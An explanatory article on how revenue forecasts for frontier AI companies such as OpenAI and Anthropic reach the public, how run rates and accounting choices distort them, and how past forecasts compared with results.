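# Revenue forecasts for frontier AI companies and how much weight to give them

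## What a revenue forecast is and how it becomes public

A revenue forecast is a stated expectation of what customers will pay a company in a future period. Investors use forecasts to value shares, and suppliers use them to judge whether a company will be able to pay its bills. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two whose finances draw the most attention are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell subscriptions and charge businesses and software developers for metered use. They also spend very large sums on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run the models, and commit to much of that spending years before any customer pays for the result.

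The companies seldom publish these forecasts. They show the forecasts to investors, and everyone else gets the numbers second-hand, usually without the explanatory notes.

A forecast of Anthropic's 2028 revenue shows how information can be lost when a forecast becomes public. Shortly before Anthropic published its share-sale documents in October 2026, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, was interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. He said Anthropic's latest annualised sales figure, about $65 billion, was a third of the company's projections for 2028, which implies a forecast of roughly $195 billion.

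The $195 billion forecast for 2028 apparently came from Anthropic, but Rolfes did not specify whether it was the finance department's honest expectation or the chief executive's goal. The date of the forecast matters because Anthropic's annualised sales more than quadrupled between February and the end of July 2026, so a forecast made in the winter would have started from a much lower base than one made in the summer. The audience matters too, because a company wants to impress people who are about to buy its shares. If the $195 billion is revenue for the calendar year 2028, Anthropic's sales have to grow by about 75% a year from July 2026. If it is an annualised figure for the end of 2028, growth of less than 60% a year is enough. Rolfes thought the company was likely on track. That may be right, but how far on track it is depends on which measure the forecast uses, and the interview does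 not specify this.

### Revenue, run rates and targets

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a period under accounting rules, and an auditor can check it. If a customer pays on 1 December for a year's subscription, the company books one twelfth of the payment in December and the rest over the following eleven months. On this measure Anthropic booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million the year after and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus figures in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). (A prospectus is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the United States the form is the S-1.)

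A run rate, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. In its simplest version,

run rate = revenue of the latest month × 12.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.4 billion. That meant Anthropic was taking in a little over $115 million a month.

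No accounting standard specifies how to calculate a run rate. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the base period may be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which method it uses. Anthropic discloses its method in its amended prospectus. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and because the period is fixed, the length of the month doesn't affect the usage figure.

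Forecasts come in grades too. The Information's report contained two for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a base case of $2 billion and an optimistic case of $4 billion. A base case is the outcome that the forecaster treats as most likely, and a best case is the most favourable one it presents. A headline writer can pick either, and a reader who sees only the headline has no way to tell. (Anthropic beat both.)

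A target is a figure that management sets as a goal. Managers may set it above what they expect, as a stretch goal to push the sales force, or below, to be sure of meeting it. News reports tend not to distinguish targets from expectations. Forlini, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* story of early December 2026, wrote that OpenAI was struggling to hit its fourth-quarter targets and that its run rate, at roughly $50 billion, was about 20% below internal expectations. The targets and the expectations may or may not be the same figures. A 20% shortfall is ordinary if it is measured against a stretch goal, but if it is measured against the company's base case, a month before the end of the year, it means the company misjudged its own near future.

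### How a run rate misleads

A run rate describes a full year only if sales stay flat. Suppose instead that the run rate grows at a steady percentage pace, multiplies by a factor G over the year, and ends at R. It must have started at R/G. At a point t in the year, with t running from 0 to 1, it stands at (R/G)·Gᵗ, and the year's revenue is the area under that curve:

revenue = ∫₀¹ (R/G)·Gᵗ dt = R(1 − 1/G) / ln G.

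If a company's run rate doubles over the year, its revenue for that year is 72% of its year-end run rate, compared with 40% if the run rate grows ninefold.

Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025, from about $1 billion to about $9 billion. The $9 billion figure comes from a company announcement collected by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). With these figures, the formula gives 9 × (1 − 1/9) / ln 9, or about $3.6 billion, for the year's revenue. Recognised revenue was $4.6 billion, so the formula's estimate was about $1 billion too low, while the year-end run rate was nearly twice the year's actual sales.

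Rounding cannot explain that. Even a closing run rate of $10 billion would bring the formula only to $3.9 billion. The formula is off because it assumes steady growth, and the quarterly figures show where that assumption fails. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Rolfes gave $787 million for the second quarter, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1,382 million for the third. The first and fourth quarters can be calculated by subtraction.

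| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue under steady growth ($ billion) | Recognised revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Third | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Fourth | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| Year | 3.64 | 4.60 |

Anthropic grew faster than the steady path in the spring and summer and slower at the end of the year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports a run rate of $4 billion in July 2025, while steady growth would have brought it to between $3.0 billion and $3.6 billion. In the fourth quarter, the company booked revenue at an average annual pace of $8.2 billion, already close to its year-end run rate of $9 billion. Growth early in a year adds revenue for more months, so the two measures are compatible, and the missing billion gives no reason to suspect that Anthropic inflated its run rate.

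A run rate can understate revenue for the year ahead. Anthropic entered 2026 with a run rate of $9 billion and recognised $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

A run rate also covers a short window, and forecasts extrapolated from it can vary widely depending on the window chosen. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion for 31 October 2026, while its recognised revenue for the third quarter, multiplied by four, comes to $67.8 billion. Ehsan attributes the gap to the different periods and calculates that the run rate was near $71 billion at the end of September, so it rose about 14% in October. A year of growth at that monthly rate would multiply sales almost fivefold. But the run rate had been above $65 billion at the end of July, and a year at the average pace of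 August and September would multiply sales by only about 1.7. Anthropic warned in the filing that its run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

One customer can change a company's run rate substantially. Willison repeats an anecdote from the news site Axios in which an anonymous consultant said a client spent $500 million on Claude in one month after forgetting to set usage limits. The story may be exaggerated, but multiplying that spending by twelve would add $6 billion to the run rate. Anthropic's run rate can also include sales to customers it later finds to be breaking its rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports the company's estimate that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026.

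### Gross and net revenue

Many customers buy access to AI models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each platform keeps a share of the payment. If a customer pays $100 to use a model and the platform keeps $20, the AI company receives $80. The company has the same $80 left whether it counts the sale gross, as $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or net, as $80 of revenue.

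Accountants choose between gross and net revenue by asking who controls the service before the customer gets it. A company that controls the service reports gross revenue, while an agent selling another company's product reports net. The choice doesn't affect profit, but in this example it makes a company reporting gross look 25% bigger than an identical business reporting net. It also changes the revenue multiple, which is the company's value divided by its revenue. If the company is worth $1,000, the multiple is 10 on gross revenue and 12.5 on net.

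Anthropic's prospectus counts cloud-marketplace sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The difference could be large, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, as Nolan reports. If the partners' share were 20%, an invented figure, switching to net accounting, which excludes that share, would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.3 billion with no change in sales. A company can therefore appear to miss or beat a forecast only because the forecast and the result were calculated differently.

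### How the figures get out

Most forecasts first appear in presentations to investors. A company that is raising money shows its projections to prospective investors, and an investor, banker or employee describes them to a reporter. In 2026, for instance, it became public that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieces together what outsiders knew before the filing, adds that the company cautioned investors that later quarters might not be profitable. That warning became public, but reports usually omit the range around a forecast's central figure and the assumptions behind it, such as prices, customer growth and compute arriving on time.

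Reports are more reliable when the reporter has seen a document. *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (Axios, 2026) says that documents seen by Bloomberg in August 2026 put Anthropic's second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, and the prospectus later showed $11.555 billion. Reuters reviewed a draft of the prospectus in September and found 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, which also proved accurate. But a leaked draft can be out of date. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the draft's figure for infrastructure spending as at least $518 billion over a decade. The amended prospectus of 2 November put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after September. Leaked memos and forecasts also go out of date, and readers seldom learn which version a source had.

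Companies also release figures themselves, at times they choose. Anthropic announced run rates of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, the first and last alongside fundraising news. Willison argues against dismissing such numbers just because they come from the company, because lying to investors who have just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud and the true figures were going to appear in the prospectus anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic made the numbers up, but a weaker reason to doubt that it chose flattering measures and timing, which is legal. Companies can also leave figures out. Anthropic's announcement that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus was a few sentences long and contained no financial figures.

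The prospectus is the fullest source on past results, although its quarterly statements for 2026 were unaudited, as Rijo notes. It is a poor source of forecasts, which come from bank analysts who build their own models and show them to clients. Unlike most leaks, an analyst's forecast has a named author and usually a date. But the analyst may have relied on guidance from the company, and the bank may be earning a fee for selling the shares.

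Court records and partners' financial reports give indirect information about an AI company's finances. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over budgets and internal messages that it never meant for investors. These are strong evidence of what managers believed at the time, but the lawyers on each side select them to win a case, companies ask judges to black out commercial figures, and the forecasts may be years old by the time anyone outside reads them. Partners that are public companies have to report their own results, which usually reveal only a little about the AI company's business. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its stake in Anthropic, but, as Ehsan observes, Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic.

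Many of these reports rest on "a person familiar with the matter", whose identity the reporter knows but the reader does not. Such sources are sometimes exactly right. At the end of May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters column in which one described Anthropic's run-rate formula, which includes multiplying 28 days of revenue by 13, and the prospectus later gave the same formula. But the formula was an existing fact that the person could look up. An insider can confirm that a forecast appeared in a certain document on a certain day, but may not know whether management has since replaced it, and knows no better than anyone else whether it will come true. The reader also can't tell whether the person owns shares or wants to buy some cheaply.

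Repetition alone does not make a figure more reliable, because a figure that appears in twenty outlets may still come from only one person. Dina said that The Next Web had not seen the draft prospectus and was relying on Reuters. Forlini's account of OpenAI's slowdown likewise relies on the *Wall Street Journal*'s anonymous sources.

### What American law requires

A private company in the United States does not have to publish its accounts until it sells shares to the public through a registered offering, lists on an exchange, or acquires enough shareholders. For a company with more than $10 million in assets, the threshold is 2,000 holders, or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors, and the law excludes many shares that employees received as pay. Even before then, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids material misstatements in the sale of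 any security, including private sales. Willison's argument relies on this rule. An investor who sues under it must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is hard to prove for a forecast.

A company that wants to go public can first send the SEC a confidential draft of its filing. Anthropic did so in June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. As Tully explains, it then had to wait 15 days before pitching the shares on a roadshow. The SEC's review doesn't guarantee that a prospectus is accurate or complete, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

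The prospectus contained no revenue forecast, as Ehsan notes. On future growth, Anthropic told investors that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". SEC policy encourages projections that have a reasonable basis, but companies leave them out of prospectuses because of the legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive anyone, so an optimistic projection followed by a bad year exposes the company to lawsuits.

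A safe harbour for forward-looking statements protects established public companies against such suits. Congress created it in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, and it is now section 27A of the Securities Act. It blocks private lawsuits over a forecast if the forecast comes with meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and it covers only companies that already file public reports. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, does cover forecasts in a first prospectus, but only if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and few companies going public want to argue about that in court.

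Private pitches are also outside the safe harbour, but section 11 doesn't apply to them, and the professional investors who hear them have usually waived any claim that they relied on the projections. So companies include forecasts in their pitches and leave them out of the prospectus. Now that Anthropic has sold its shares and reports publicly, it can issue forecasts under the safe harbour like any other listed company. OpenAI is still private, and its forecasts reach the public mainly through investors and the reporters they talk to. According to Forlini, it plans to go public in 2027.

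## OpenAI's long-range forecasts and what followed

Since 2022, reporters have obtained five sets of OpenAI's revenue forecasts, all from documents or briefings for investors. Three of the years they cover have ended, so the early forecasts can be checked against results. The later ones show how OpenAI revised its expectations for years still to come.

### The forecasts and the results

Reuters obtained the first set of forecasts in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) cited three people briefed on OpenAI's pitch, who said the company expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. This was a bold forecast, as OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million, according to reporting by The Information cited in Fortune (2023). ChatGPT was free, and some large venture-capital firms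 had declined to invest in 2022 because they doubted OpenAI could compete with Google.

OpenAI took in about $1 billion in 2023, five times its forecast. ChatGPT, which the company was not yet selling when it made the forecast, brought in $700 million of that, according to *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024).

OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $11.6 billion in 2025, according to documents it was circulating for a funding round in September 2024, which Isaac and Griffith of the *New York Times* saw. Their article, originally titled *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money*, also gives a revenue forecast of $100 billion for 2029 and a plan to raise ChatGPT's $20 monthly price by $2 before the end of 2024 and to $44 within five years. The cheapest paid plan still cost $20 in spring 2025.

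The next two sets of forecasts give yearly figures to 2030. The Information reported the first in April 2025, based on documents from the winter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* reproduces the numbers. Investors received the second that summer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) gives the details. In February 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI now expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The Information puts the figure at $284 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the February forecast for the nearer years.

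OpenAI's forecasts of its annual revenue, in billions of dollars, were:

| Date of forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0.2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| September 2024 | – | 3.7 | 11.6 | – | – | – | 100 | – |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 13 | 29 | 54 | 86 | 125 | 174 |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | 13 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 145 | 200 |
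| February 2026 | – | – | – | 30 | 62 | – | – | 284 |
| **Result** | about 1 | 3.7 | 13.07 | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |

The results for 2024 and 2025 come from audited accounts seen by Ed Zitron, a writer known for his attacks on AI companies' finances. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, says the *Financial Times* verified them. For the years that have ended, the ratios of result to forecast are:

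| Year | Date of forecast | Forecast ($ billion) | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | December 2022 | 0.2 | about 5 |
| 2024 | December 2022 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | September 2024 | 3.7 | 1.00 |
| 2025 | September 2024 | 11.6 | 1.13 |
| 2025 | Early 2025 | about 12.7 | 1.03 |
| 2025 | Summer 2025 | about 13.0 | 1.01 |

(The Decoder's articles give the differences between successive 2025 figures, which makes it possible to recover a decimal place that the rounded $13 billion hides.)

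None of these forecasts turned out too high. But OpenAI made three of the six during the year they describe, and a company that sells subscriptions knows in September roughly what it will earn by December. The longest-range forecast in the table, made in December 2022, had a two-year horizon and was a large underestimate, as actual revenue in 2024 was almost four times the forecast.

How far revenue beat expectations also depends on which forecast or target is used for comparison. Telecomlive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*, repeating a CNBC report, says OpenAI's 2025 revenue surpassed a target of $10 billion, which would be a ratio of actual to target revenue of 1.31. That target is lower than even the September 2024 forecast, so it may have been set low deliberately.

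The forecasts for 2026 will probably prove too low as well. OpenAI has since projected about $35 billion for the full year (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026), and its run rate was nearing $50 billion by September (Dina, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, 2026).

OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 hardly changed across its last three sets of forecasts, while its forecast for 2030 rose by 63%. In the February 2026 revision, almost all of the increase was in the later years, which can't be checked against actual revenue for years. Compared with the previous summer's forecasts, OpenAI added nothing to 2026, about 3% to 2027 and 42% to 2030. The Information reported that the five-year outlook was about 27% higher. If that refers to the five-year sum, the combined forecast for 2028 and 2029 rose from $245 billion to roughly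 $300 billion.

### What the 2030 figure consists of

In early 2025 OpenAI expected much of its later growth to come from agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for users, and from free ChatGPT users. It had barely begun to sell agents and had not decided how to earn money from free users. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* quotes The Information's summary that OpenAI expected agents and other new products together to outsell ChatGPT by the end of the decade.

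Product figures are available for both forecasts made in 2025, and they changed a good deal in the half year between them. API revenue, shown in the table in billions of dollars, is what developers pay to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Product | 2025, as forecast in early 2025 | 2025, as forecast in summer 2025 | 2029, as forecast in early 2025 | 2029, as forecast in summer 2025 |
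|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| API | 2 | 2 | 22 | 15 |
| Agents | 3 | 1 | 28 | 25 |
| New products and free users | – | – | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 125 | 145 |

OpenAI's total revenue forecast for 2025 was right, but its breakdown by product was wrong. OpenAI cut its forecast for agents by two thirds within months, and ChatGPT subscriptions made up the difference. The Japanese investor SoftBank had planned to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's agent products, as much as the entire agent forecast for 2025. It paid OpenAI $867 million that year, according to Zitron. Some of the agent shortfall may reflect how the revenue was categorized, because OpenAI planned to build its agent more deeply into ChatGPT, and customers who want an agent may buy a better subscription instead.

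The summer forecast for 2030 was $200 billion, with $90 billion from ChatGPT, $25 billion from the API, $25 billion from agents, and $60 billion from new products and free users. Agents, new products and free users make up 43% of the total. Even the ChatGPT forecast was ambitious. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) calculates that the $50 billion OpenAI expected from ChatGPT in 2028 equals 210 million subscriptions at $20 a month, when the latest count, from April 2025, was 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds. At the same price, $90 billion would require 375 million subscriptions.

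By February 2026 OpenAI had changed its forecast of where its 2030 revenue would come from. It expected about $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from business versions of ChatGPT, $47.5 billion from the API and $15 billion from hardware and other new products. Business sales of ChatGPT were $2 billion in 2025, so they would have to double every year for five years to reach the forecast.

That list has no separate line for advertising, but The Information later reported that OpenAI expected $102 billion from it in 2030, with the same $284 billion total. Only the consumer line is large enough to include that amount. If the list and the advertising figure come from the same forecast, consumers would pay OpenAI about $50 billion in subscriptions and other charges in 2030, and advertisers would pay about twice that.

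Advertising and hardware together make up 41% of the $284 billion. In the early 2025 forecast for 2029, agents and other new products made up 42%. The share expected from new businesses barely changed in a year, even though those businesses went from mostly agents to mostly advertising. OpenAI may have settled on a growth path first and then looked for products to fill it, but the shares would look the same if it had dropped a weak idea for a stronger one.

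### The advertising forecast

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Within a couple of months it was telling investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The projections assume 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. Dividing one by the other gives

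$100 billion ÷ 2.75 billion users ≈ $36 per weekly user per year.

OpenAI's earlier forecasts were much lower. In one, it projected average revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030, The Decoder reported in 2025.

The natural comparison is Meta, which reported about $160.6 billion of advertising revenue for 2024 and 3.35 billion people using its apps daily that December, or about $48 per person. OpenAI therefore appears to need only three quarters as much revenue from each user as Meta already earns.

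But Meta's figure is per daily user and OpenAI's is per weekly user, and many people who open ChatGPT once a week don't open it every day. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to have 900 million daily users in 2030 out of 2 billion weekly ones, a ratio of 45%. If the ratio holds, 2.75 billion weekly users means about 1.24 billion daily users, and

$100 billion ÷ 1.24 billion users ≈ $81 per daily user per year.

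That is about 1.7 times Meta's revenue per person in 2024. Meta's figure will probably be higher by 2030, which would narrow the gap, but Meta took two decades to build its advertising business.

The comparison is even less favorable to OpenAI's forecast when it starts from the point at which each company had about 1 billion users. Facebook ended 2012 with just over 1 billion monthly users and $4.3 billion of advertising revenue. Four years later, its advertising revenue was $26.9 billion. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026), and it forecasts $100 billion of advertising revenue four years later. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, concluded in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026) that OpenAI's case was different, though the company was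 plainly hoping to repeat their growth.

A chatbot could plausibly earn more per user than a social network. Axios points out that Facebook has to infer what people might want to buy, whereas ChatGPT's users often type it in. Someone who asks which dishwasher fits a small kitchen is worth a lot to a dishwasher company. But most of the users OpenAI still has to win live outside the rich countries where advertisers pay the most. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in Asia and the Pacific.

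The assumption of 2.75 billion weekly users by the end of 2030 is demanding too. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, reported 800 million weekly users in late 2025, up from 500 million in March, and compared this with Instagram's 3 billion monthly users. The number had reached 910 million by February 2026, though OpenAI had reportedly wanted a billion by the end of 2025. It passed a billion before the end of August. Reaching 2.75 billion from there would take about 34 million new weekly users a month, while the average since the 800 million announcement was somewhere above 20 million.

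The first year's figure is already close to settled, and it looks like a clear miss. OpenAI said on 31 August 2026 that its advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November. It is possible to put a generous ceiling on the year from these figures. Suppose that OpenAI earned at the $1 billion rate from mid-February to the end of August, at the $2 billion rate through the autumn, and at the $3 billion rate for all of December:

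(6.5 ÷ 12) × 1 + (3 ÷ 12) × 2 + (1 ÷ 12) × 3 ≈ $1.3 billion.

The true number must be lower if the business grew steadily, since its run rate was only $100 million in the spring. Assuming smoother growth between the reported run rates gives about $0.8 billion. So OpenAI will probably finish 2026 with between a third and a half of the $2.5 billion in advertising revenue it forecast only months earlier. If that forecast was actually for a year-end run rate and somebody described it as annual revenue, OpenAI has beaten it, at least for the days around Cyber Monday.

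OpenAI's advertising run rate would have to grow steadily from $3 billion to about nine times that during 2027 to bring in $11 billion that year. New advertising businesses can grow very fast, and this one has gone from nothing to billions in under a year, so a late start doesn't rule out the 2030 figure. But reaching it requires faster growth than OpenAI told investors to expect.

### Losses and cash burn

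OpenAI's expected losses grew along with its expected revenue, and faster. Cash burn is the amount by which the cash a company spends exceeds the cash it receives. The Decoder's February 2026 article gives three vintages of OpenAI's forecast, in billions of dollars, with minus signs for burn:

| Year | Early 2025 | Summer 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
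| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Sum, 2025 to 2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 |

The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash, about $80 billion more than it had expected six months earlier. Over the same six months, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2025 to 2029 by about $41 billion, roughly half the increase in expected cash burn.

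In its next revision, in February 2026, OpenAI added $30 billion to its expected cash burn for 2026 and 2027 but only about $2 billion to its expected revenue for those years. The timing was worse for investors than in the previous revision, because they would put in the money soon but the extra sales would come around the end of the decade.

Part of the increase came from the cost of running models for customers, which quadrupled in 2025 because demand exceeded OpenAI's expectations and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell to 33%, against a target of 46%. OpenAI also lowered its margin targets for later years to between 52% and 67%; it had earlier aimed for 70% by 2029. Training is the larger expense, at nearly $440 billion through 2030.

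In the table's 2030 row, OpenAI's revenue forecast rose from $174 billion to $284 billion, but the cash it expected to have left over stayed at about $40 billion. Its expected spending for that year therefore also rose by about $110 billion. OpenAI may plan to spend all the additional revenue on growth, or whoever built the spreadsheet may have needed it to end with a healthy surplus and adjusted revenue until it did. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the assumptions, and those have not leaked.

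Accounting losses tell a gloomier story than cash burn. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast of $44 billion in total losses from 2023 to the end of 2028 and a $14 billion profit in 2029. It seems to belong to the September 2024 vintage, since it has the same $100 billion of revenue for 2029. According to the audited accounts, OpenAI's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 alone came to $29.7 billion. (The forecast may have left out pay in shares, as the loss estimate in the *Times*'s documents did, so the comparison is rough.)

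By summer 2025 OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). In the same documents, OpenAI forecast spending of $22 billion and a loss of $9 billion for 2025. Its audited accounts for that year show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The $9 billion matches OpenAI's forecast of cash burn, and the company burned slightly less cash than that. If the figure was instead meant as a forecast of operating loss, the actual loss was more than twice as large. The audited net loss was $38.5 billion, mostly because of a $41.6 billion accounting charge on investors' convertible interests and warrants, recorded in the year OpenAI converted to a for-profit company.

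### Whether the distant figures are guesses

Sceptics attacked these numbers from the start. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, wrote that the early 2025 figures made no sense, and cited Zitron's complaint that reporters were accepting whatever OpenAI told them. A year later Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, which had broken most of the stories, advised OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range forecasts. He asked how anyone could take a figure for 2030 seriously, and recalled that the investor Jim Chanos had suggested in February 2026 that the forecasts were maybe "just guesses".

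OpenAI responds to doubts about its forecasts by pointing to its growth. At the end of October 2025, a podcast host asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, how a company with $13 billion of revenue could make $1.4 trillion of commitments. Altman replied, "We do plan for revenue to grow steeply. Revenue is growing steeply" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the same programme that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen from it. Nadella is not neutral, since Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, but he had presumably seen more of its plans than any journalist.

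The results for 2025 support these forecasts. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* (2025) that revenue was $4.3 billion in the first six months. OpenAI then sold twice as much in the second half, which brought its revenue for the year to $13 billion. In October, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fitted a trend to OpenAI's run rate and projected that it would exceed $20 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $21.4 billion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, citing The Information.

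Altman's own remarks were looser than his company's documents. He told the podcast host that OpenAI was making "well more" than $13 billion a year. Recognised revenue for 2025 turned out to be $13.07 billion, so his claim holds only for the run rate. When the host suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" OpenAI's forecast for 2027 was then $60 billion, and it was still only $62 billion in February. (A newer projection has $105 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), which calls the figure unverified.)

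He also described the plan as "a forward bet" that ChatGPT would keep growing and that OpenAI would succeed in cloud computing, in consumer devices and in automating science. That description is fair, and it partly supports the sceptics, because OpenAI's good record is for total revenue up to two years ahead, mostly from ChatGPT. That record is much weaker evidence about 2030, when two fifths of revenue is supposed to come from advertising and hardware. But a forecast can also turn out too low because of a new product. ChatGPT earned nothing at the end of 2022 and brought in most of OpenAI's revenue a year later.

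Calling OpenAI's revenue forecast a guess is too strong for 2027 but about right for 2030, because small differences in growth compound. OpenAI's revenue multiplied by 3.5 in 2025, but it can grow more slowly and still reach $284 billion in 2030. If revenue is $35 billion in 2026, that would take growth of about 69% a year. Such growth would still be extraordinary for a company that large. Epoch AI found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in as little as three years. If growth averages 50% a year, revenue in 2030 would be $177 billion, and at 40% it would be $134 billion. OpenAI's results through 2025 are consistent with all three growth rates.

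## Anthropic's forecasts and what its prospectus showed

Anthropic's sales exceeded its forecasts even faster than OpenAI's did. By October 2026 the company had taken in more that year than it had forecast for all of 2027 in its best case. Its prospectus, published that month and amended in November, gives recognised revenue for every quarter since the start of 2025, which allows a close comparison between forecasts and results.

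### How early sales overtook the forecasts

Most of the forecasts reached the public through The Information. The set with the $2 billion base case for 2025 ran to 2027, when Anthropic's base case was $12 billion and its best case was $34.5 billion. In November 2025 the site reported that Anthropic expected up to $70 billion in 2028. Early in 2026 the company expected up to $18 billion for 2026, $55 billion for 2027 and $148 billion for 2029. "Up to" usually means a best case, so the table treats these last four figures as best cases.

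Other forecasts became public without a label. In December 2025, Anthropic projected a run rate of $32 billion by the end of 2026. By August 2026, it expected $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which fits the remark by Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst.

| Date of forecast | Period | Case | Measure | Forecast ($ billion) | Result so far ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2025 | Base | Revenue | 2 | 4.6 |
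| Early 2025 | 2025 | Best | Revenue | 4 | 4.6 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | Base | Revenue | 12 | 16.3 in the first half of 2026 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | Best | Revenue | 34.5 | 33.2 in the first nine months of 2026 |
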